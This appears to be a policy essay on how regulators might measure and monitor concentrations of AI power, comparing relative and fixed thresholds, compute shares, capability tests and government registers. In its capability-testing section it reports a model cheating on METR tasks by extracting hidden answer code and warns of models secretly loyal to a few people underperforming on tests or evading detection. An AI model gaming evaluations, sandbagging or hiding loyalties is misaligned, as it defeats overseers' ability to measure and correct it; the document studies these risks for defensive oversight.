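Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants its AI models to behave, includes a similar test. Claude is supposed to judge whether someone's attempt to use or gain power is legitimate by considering the process (for instance, winning an election or committing fraud), whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and a free press, and whether the person is acting openly. It is supposed to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power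 even if the request comes from Anthropic.

These questions help distinguish actors that a threshold on AI alone would treat the same, such as two equally capable companies, one with an independent board and outside auditors and the other controlled entirely by its chief executive.

It would still be risky to exempt the company with the independent board. A data centre takes years to build, but a chief executive with enough votes can replace a board in a day, and a president can dismiss an inspector almost as quickly. AI might even help remove the checks. A regulator could instead count how many independent checks would have to fail before one person could use the company's full capability against the state. If only one would have to fail, the company needs urgent attention however well that check is working, whereas with four the regulator has time to respond when the first one fails.

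### The European Union's threshold

The main AI laws in force aim to prevent other harms, such as biological weapons attacks, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Lawmakers still have to choose between relative and fixed thresholds for these laws, so their experience is useful here.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

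Under the EU AI Act, a model poses a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". *Recital 111* defines these in relative terms, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act also uses a fixed threshold. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

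The two tests can disagree in either direction. A model may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP but be far behind the best. Its developer can then contest the classification by showing what the model can and can't do, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in its account of the Commission's guidelines. An efficient model below the line may match the best, and the Commission can then designate it. The final legal classification therefore depends on how the model compares with others. The compute figure determines whether the developer must notify the Commission, which has to find models below the line itself.

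The fixed threshold has shrunk quickly relative to the largest training runs. When the EU institutions agreed on the Act in December 2023, it was a fifth of the compute used in the largest known run, about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of the compute used to train frontier models at about six months. At that pace, the threshold would have been 5% of the largest run a year later and just over 1% after two years.

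Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as example reasons. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if it is meant to cover every model above some level of capability, because developers can reach that level with less compute. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, the growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise it.

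So far, the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July.

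Researchers who advised the Commission would make the threshold openly relative. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, because better algorithms make it harder to tie a compute figure to a level of capability. They add that compute has become a weaker guide as developers get more from techniques such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers. Heim, one of the team, had argued with Koessler in an earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), that regulators should use compute as a first filter and then evaluate the models it picks out. Another study for the Commission, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes comparing models' capability directly, using statistics to condense many benchmark scores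 into a simple measure.

Picking out the top 10 or 20 models makes sense if new dangers appear first at the frontier, but it would be a poor rule for guarding against seizures of power. Suppose a model is good enough to replace the officials who might refuse an illegal order. It drops off the list once 20 better models exist, but a president can still use it.

The Act can also cover models that are not advanced. Under the recital, a model can pose a systemic risk because of its effect on the European market "due to its reach". A study led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, and argues that wide use can make even a mediocre model harmful, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Reach is a closer measure of power over people than training compute is. If half a country's voters get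 their news from one chatbot, its owner could influence an election even if a rival has a more capable model.

### How many models each threshold catches

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed and relative compute thresholds by the end of 2028. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals for 2028.

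| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total to date | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total to date | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows count all models released so far, while the last row counts only each year's new ones. But the number of new models that exceed the fixed thresholds also rises every year. In the median forecasts, about 22 new models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and about 48 in 2028.

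To get these figures, Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in recent years, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took roughly 90%. The number of models covered by the relative threshold stays stable because training runs of all sizes grow at the same rate. If every run becomes four times as large, the same number are within a factor of ten of the largest.

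When Kumar and Manning applied the model to 2020–2023, its 90% intervals contained all the actual counts, but they had built the model with data from 2017 to 2023, so this result supports it less than a test on new data would. Their database also leaves out many smaller models, so the median forecasts for fixed thresholds are probably too low. They count only released models, and a company planning to seize power might never release its best one.

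A stable number of cases is convenient for a regulator with a fixed staff. But Kumar and Manning point out that the choice also depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, a model the size of today's largest will be a tenth the size of the largest in about 20 months. From then on, a relative rule wouldn't apply to a new model of that size, even if it was just as capable of breaking into the same government's computers.

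The number of models also differs from the number of actors. If 12 companies owned the 165 models, a regulator concerned with power would have 12 cases to examine and would want to assess what each company could do with all its models combined.

### California's two fixed amounts

A relative threshold can use lead time instead of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, but notes that regulators more often use compute, revenue or spending. A company knows its own revenue, but it can't know how far behind the best it is if a rival has an unreleased model.

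California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses two such amounts. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer with heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

A company has to exceed both limits before these heavier duties apply, so SB 53 shares the main weakness of that approach. A start-up could raise $3 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and avoid the heavier duties because it had hardly any customers. Both limits are absolute, and the $500 million revenue limit is the same whether a company has 1% of the market or 90%. The revenue limit reasonably spares small companies a burden, but revenue is a weak indicator of danger.

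SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, this could leave out a bloodless coup. The governor's expert group had advised lawmakers in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) to choose thresholds that fit their policy goals and to keep the ability to replace the metric as well as the number. From 2027, California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

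### What experts want from thresholds

Experts mostly favour using several measures. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. Of the 379 invited, 166 took part.

They agreed that there should be thresholds with different roles and metrics (an average of 1.13), and that some should rest on what models can do and how well developers have protected them (also 1.13). They were close to neutral about having any thresholds based on training compute (0.28), and no statement divided them more. They agreed more strongly that regulators shouldn't use compute alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

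Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute even as a first filter (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). Companies might know better than outsiders how poorly compute predicts risk, but they would also face the extra scrutiny. Respondents saw conflicts of interest as a serious problem in setting thresholds (1.54).

None of the 98 statements was about a developer's share of AI or its lead over rivals. The closest, that authorities should periodically update thresholds according to the state of the art, got strong support (1.47). That could mean raising a compute threshold to follow the frontier or lowering it so that it keeps matching the same level of capability, so the answers don't show which measure the experts would prefer. The statements about compute and capability may also have led the experts to think that thresholds should apply to models. A survey about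 the people who control models might have had different results.

### When rivals change a company's duties

AI companies' safety policies mostly define dangerous capabilities in absolute terms, but several allow the company's response to depend on what competitors do. For example, OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases an equally capable system without comparable safeguards.

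Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old policy promised a pause in development if the company couldn't make a model safe enough. Under the new one, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A pause therefore depends on both measures, since the model has to be dangerous and the company has to be ahead.

Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework put the comparison into the threshold itself, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out a catastrophic attack. A Meta model would not meet that threshold if a rival's public model already enabled the same attack.

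Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules can loosen restraints as more companies develop dangerous models. Suppose five companies develop equally dangerous models in the same month. None has a significant lead, so a company with Anthropic's rule wouldn't have to pause. If one of the five releases its model without safeguards, a company with OpenAI's rule could weaken its own.

The companies have a fair argument for this when the threat is terrorism. A terrorist will use the least protected model available, so one careful company can't prevent the attack and may lose its position to careless ones. The argument is weaker for seizures of power. If five chief executives could each override a country's institutions, restraining one of them would reduce the number of threats from five to four, even if the others remained unrestrained.

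Anthropic's rule is at least somewhat useful to someone who fears exclusive access, because it allows for a pause when the company is far ahead. But Anthropic has to judge its own lead, and it has a commercial interest in finding that the lead is small.

All of these policies also concern what the developer must do with a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that company frameworks and compute laws barely address who may obtain a capability once it exists, which matters at least as much for a seizure of power.

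### The higher of two scores

American bank regulation has a more developed way of using both measures. The largest banks must hold extra capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) because one bank's failure could damage the whole financial system. Under rules adopted in 2015, the Federal Reserve calculates two scores for each of these banks. Each score produces a capital surcharge, and the bank must meet the higher one.

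The first score is relative. It averages the bank's share of the world's largest banks' combined total in each of five categories, including size, complexity and links with other financial firms. An average share of 2.5% gives a score of 250. The second score replaces one category with reliance on short-term funding and multiplies the bank's own figures by fixed coefficients, so it doesn't depend on what other banks do.

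Suppose a bank scores 250 on both the relative and the fixed measure, which means a surcharge of 1.5% (ignoring short-term funding). If every large bank then doubles in size, this bank's relative score stays at 250, but its fixed score rises to 500 and its surcharge to 2.5%. If instead the bank stays the same size while all the others shrink by half, its fixed score stays at 250, but its relative score rises to about 490 and its surcharge again rises to 2.5%.

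The surcharge also rises in steps, so a small error in a bank's score makes only a small difference to its duties. An AI regulator could likewise raise requirements for security and outside oversight in steps. Measurement would be harder, because AI capability has no unit comparable to the dollars in banks' audited accounts. The surcharge's fixed coefficients also become out of date. Banks complain that ordinary economic growth raises their scores, much as growing training runs push more models past 10²⁵ FLOP.

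The rule's entry test would be dangerous for an AI regulator to copy. The Federal Reserve includes a bank in the scheme only if its relative score is at least 130. If there were 100 equally large banks, each would have a 1% share and a score of 100, so none would face the surcharge, however big they all became. With the same test, an AI regulator would never calculate the second score for 100 equally powerful companies, even if each could overpower a government.

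## What each measure requires of monitoring

To calculate relative share, a regulator needs figures for every actor in the group, including foreign ones with no duty to answer. It can judge one company's absolute capability without figures for the others, but it needs much deeper access to that company. It must also examine the state or institution that the company might overpower.

### Counting compute

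Compute is the easiest input to count, because chips are physical and their makers report sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column of the table shows each developer's median estimate as a share of the total for the five.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of the five |
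|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

The intervals are too wide for a regulator to enforce a precise limit. If the other four developers match their medians, DeepMind's share could be from 18% to 36%, so the regulator couldn't tell whether DeepMind had exceeded a 30% limit.

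These figures measure who uses compute. Ownership looks very different because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Since Meta had roughly 10%, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can have owned at most about 61%, which seems inconsistent with the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs give for those three. Regulators should count owners to find out who could cut off a developer, and users to find out who could run a million copies of a model tomorrow.

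The share also depends on the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of those chips were running yet.

| Total | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold (20 million) | 9% |
| Chips running, if installation takes three months (16 million) | 11% |
| Chips running, if installation takes six months (12 million) | 15% |
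| Chips used by the five developers (6.1 million) | 28% |

OpenAI would exceed a 25% limit only in the last row. That row's total makes sense if nobody could use the world's other chips against OpenAI in a crisis. Many of those chips run other companies' models or the systems that pick posts and adverts for social media users, and the chips' owners might be able to switch some of them to defence.

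Hidden chips can make a measured share too high or too low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China and puts a significant minority of the world's compute in a category called "Other". Suppose a regulator sees a leader with 40 units of compute and rivals with a combined 60, but misses another 60. If the hidden units belong to an unknown rival, that rival is ahead with 37.5% of the true total, and the apparent leader has only 25%. If they belong to the leader, its true share is 62.5%.

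Estimates of a company's compute can depend on accounting choices. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, an analyst could assign that compute to either company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says its treatment of such arrangements may change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%.

A chip count also doesn't measure improvements in algorithms. Suppose two developers have 100,000 chips each, and one secretly finds a method that gets three times as much out of every chip. That developer still has 50% of the chips, but it has 75% of the effective compute. If both find the method, their shares stay equal, and the count doesn't show that both have become more dangerous to a third party.

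Shares of compute usually change slowly enough for a quarterly count to track. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two developers had a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, they would need two and a half years to double their share. But a single contract can change shares much faster. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents from xAI, now SpaceXAI. On the end-of-2025 figures, that deal would raise Anthropic's share of the five companies' compute from 19% to 24% and cut SpaceXAI's from 10% to 5%, although SpaceXAI would still own the chips.

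### Unreleased models and who can use them

Outsiders can compare only the models that developers have released. If two developers progress along the same path, and each model's delay is the time between its completion and its release, then

true lead = public lead + leader's delay − rival's delay

Suppose the leader appears to be two months ahead. If it holds its models back for six months and its rival waits only one, it is really seven months ahead. If the delays are reversed, the rival is three months ahead.

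A regulator therefore has to ask both companies what they have finished. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did this at one company, studying internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

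The difference is small relative to METR's 95% interval, which ran from 1.5 to 2.8. But the blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old speed. He thinks the internal results rule that out.

The regulator would also need to know who inside each company can use the strongest system. Forethought recommends that AI projects disclose who uses their systems, for what and with how much compute. A company could report the number of people who can run its best model without safeguards, and the most compute any of them can direct without a second person's approval. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so anyone able to redirect the customers' half could roughly double the compute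 available for research, or use that half for a project of their own.

An access list is easy to keep, but it is weak evidence of who has access if the chief executive can change it. Inspectors would have to compare it with the computers' logs and find out who can alter those logs.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

Compute and access are only some of the things that give one actor power over another. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), proposed an index that would cover more of them. They treat power as a relation between two actors, so the index would describe each pair separately. For an actor A with power over an actor B, it would record:

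- A's bases, which are resources such as data, money and compute
- A's means of using them, such as passing a law
- the scope, or the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect
- the degree to which A makes each of B's possible actions more or less likely
- the cost to A of exerting influence
- the cost to B of complying

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, the Pentagon's bases included its contracts and legal powers, its means included the supply chain designation, and the scope was Anthropic's limits on military use.

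The index would cover at least academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It would not aim for equality between them, since Kim and colleagues think that governments, for instance, should have more power over regulation than companies do.

The index can't be used yet because Kim and colleagues have completed only the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps in the handbook they follow for building an index. To choose indicators and data, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. Kim and colleagues accept that the indicators will be imperfect. For example, a count of press releases would only roughly measure an actor's influence over the political agenda.

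Describing pairs of actors improves on a market share because it brings the government into the comparison, but the four groups are too broad for spotting a seizure of power. A score for the whole technology sector can't show one company pulling ahead, although the final index could split the sector up. The paper describes the government group as officials who buy, regulate or make policy on technology, which leaves out the army. The index also focuses on power that actors exercise, so a company that quietly built up its capability might show up only under bases.

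### A capability test at its limit

Monitoring absolute capability requires testing what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports one of the best-known measures. METR times human experts on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs an AI model six times on each task. It fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

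Models have improved faster than the tests used to measure them. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called its expanded set of tasks nearly saturated, and by May it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's result depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

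| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research.

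Counting cheating as failure is reasonable in a test of whether a model can do honest software work. But it could hide hacking skill from a regulator worried about it, since the model cheated partly by exploiting flaws in the test environment. It would be better to report such exploits separately and test them against realistic defences.

A test can also understate a model's capability if the model holds back. Forethought warns that a model secretly loyal to a few people could underperform when they tell it to. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. METR would not necessarily be reassured by a better-behaved successor, because that model might just have learned to avoid detection.

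In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

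A high score on well-defined software tasks may therefore cause a false alarm. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest, and that between June and October the length of task they could do reliably inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart. This is a good reason not to treat a long time horizon as proof that a model could run a ministry. This evidence is less reassuring about a coup, because the plotters could make the difficult judgements themselves and leave well-defined tasks, such as breaking into a network, to the AI.

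### How much can change between tests

If a company's capability doubles every four months and a regulator tests it every six months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. A company that scores 99 on one test, just below a danger level of 100, could reach 280 by the next.

To avoid this gap, the regulator has to set its alarm below the danger level by the same factor. The table gives the alarm level for a danger level of 100 units. The last two columns assume that capability doubles every two months.

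| Time between tests | Growth, doubling in 4 months | Highest safe alarm | Growth, doubling in 2 months | Highest safe alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 84 | 1.4 times | 71 |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 59 | 2.8 times | 35 |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 35 | 8 times | 13 |
| 12 months | 8 times | 13 | 64 times | 2 |

Testing and enforcement also take time. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. If a regulator needs three months to test a model, issue an order and enforce it, testing every six months requires an alarm at about 21. With yearly tests and a two-month doubling time, the alarm would have to be set so low that it covered almost every developer.

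The calculation wrongly treats capability as a single quantity that grows smoothly. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A 2.8-fold increase in an AI's time horizon therefore doesn't make its developer 2.8 times as likely to defeat a state. A developer's capability also jumps whenever it finishes a new model, which could be the day after an inspection. Inspectors should therefore test each major model before the developer's employees start using it, as well as at fixed intervals.

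### Government records and exercises

A capability test shows only what an actor could do with AI. Whether the actor could defeat a state also depends on how that state uses AI, so a government has to monitor its own use. It could keep a register of AI systems in the army, the police, the tax office and the electoral commission. Each entry would name the supplier, the people who can give the system orders or change its software, and the staff who could take over if it failed. The register would show, for example, if one supplier could update 80% of the army's robots at once, even if the robots reported to 50 different commanders.

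American civilian agencies already publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The armed forces and intelligence agencies are exempt from publishing theirs, although those are the inventories that matter most for guarding against a coup. Longview Philanthropy suggests that governments treat chat logs and records of AI agents' actions as official records that they must keep. It also wants judges to control access to these records, because they could be used to watch officials. The legislature or a court should hold a copy, since a president planning to override them might delete the originals.

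The register should also cover factories. Forethought argues for judging a factory by what it could produce, whatever its owner intends. An automated plant that makes delivery drones may need closer oversight than a small weapons workshop if it could quickly and discreetly switch to making armed drones.

Exercises can test whether people and machines would refuse an unlawful order, which records don't show. A defence ministry could send units a forged order to occupy a broadcaster and see who calls to check it. An electoral commission could recount a district by hand with its AI systems switched off. Forethought recommends a similar exercise inside AI companies, in which a red team (testers who play the attacker) tries to obtain a model without safeguards and to insert a secret loyalty into another model.

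Even if every unit in a small sample refuses an order to support a coup, enough others might obey for it to succeed. If 14% of an army's units would obey, a ministry that tested 20 units at random would still see all of them refuse about one time in twenty, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Some coups have needed only a few battalions, far less than 14% of an army. The ministry can test AI-controlled units thousands of times, which reduces the statistical uncertainty, but all copies of a system may share a flaw that the testers didn't think of.

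### What developers must disclose

When Forethought published its report in April 2025, no rule required developers to tell the public what their internal models could do. That is still largely true, although regulators now receive more information.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developers make these assessments themselves, and the public has no right to see the summaries.

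Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model. But most of the Act's duties apply to models that developers put on the European market, and the Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

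These rules help a little with monitoring absolute capability, and much less with monitoring relative share. None requires a developer to report its lead over its rivals, its share of the world's compute or the number of people who can use its best model without safeguards.

Voluntary inspections have gone deeper, but the companies have kept control over publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. According to Infobae, METR saw far more at Anthropic, but the company removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

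Anthropic said that publishing the material might speed up other developers. A regulator who fears a single leader might welcome that effect, while one who fears many capable actors would not. A confidential report to several public bodies would serve both better. Forethought suggests including expert agencies and legislators from all the major parties, so that the government in power can't keep the findings to itself.

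### Remedies that work against each other

The two measures also call for opposite responses once monitoring has found a problem. Suppose a developer has 300 units of capability, three rivals have 100 each, and 200 are enough to overpower a government. The leader has half of the total and is the only company that can overpower the government. If a regulator makes it give all its technology to its rivals, all four have 300 units. The leader's share falls to 25%, but four companies can now overpower the government. If the regulator instead stops the technology from spreading, the government still faces only one such company, but that company keeps its 50% share.

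Forethought proposes giving dangerous capabilities to several trusted actors rather than to one or to everybody, with different rules for each kind. It would share strategic planning widely, because everyone who might resist a power grab could use the advice. It would give employees and auditors the ability to do AI research, so that no small group could insert loyalties that others can't detect. It would keep military capabilities restricted and have several government bodies oversee them. For cyber capabilities, it recommends a staged release that starts with the people who secure critical systems, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

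Early access helps defenders only if they install fixes before open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken four to seven months on cyber tasks. A defender such as an intelligence agency might also keep a flaw secret and exploit it, which is why Forethought wants several parties to monitor defensive work.

For some capabilities, a head start doesn't help much. Programmers can repair a browser before they release the tool that breaks it, but there is no similar way to repair a civil service before releasing AI that can replace its officials. The protection in that case is a rule about which jobs must stay with people, and it has to remain in force long after the release.

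Longview favours spreading compute among allied democracies while keeping that group well ahead of authoritarian rivals. This could reduce the danger from any one member, but only if the members are independent of each other and remain democracies. If a member suffered a coup, the coup's leaders would control its data centres.

Dividing control within a company avoids much of the conflict, because it reduces what one person can do and doesn't create another holder. Suppose a company's unrestricted model runs only if three of five keyholders agree, and each independently has a 10% chance of going along with a plot. The chance that at least three do is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. The protection disappears if the chief executive appoints all five.

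Independent oversight also leaves the leader's share and the number of holders unchanged. But overseers may see only what the company shows them, and may have weaker AI than the company. If they also get the power to direct the systems, they become another group that could seize power. It would be safer if one body could inspect a system, another could stop it, and neither could use it.

### Indicators and their errors

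No indicator covers every danger, so a regulator would need several. The table shows where each is most likely to mislead.

| Indicator | Measure it serves | What it can miss | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | Relative | Hidden chips and better algorithms | A company whose chips mostly choose posts and adverts |
| Lead over the nearest rival | Relative | Unreleased models | A long lead with a weak model, as with GPT-4 in 2023 |
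| People with unrestricted access | Relative, within a company | Copies and permissions that the access list leaves out | A new model that only a few safety testers may use |
| Capability tests | Absolute | Deliberate underperformance and growth between tests | High scores on tidy tasks that don't carry over to real work |
| Register of AI in armies and government | Absolute | Secret or falsified entries | Heavy use of AI in jobs where nobody would need to refuse an order |
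| Exercises with unlawful orders | Absolute | Units that refuse only because they recognise a test | A unit that obeys because the exercise made the order look lawful |
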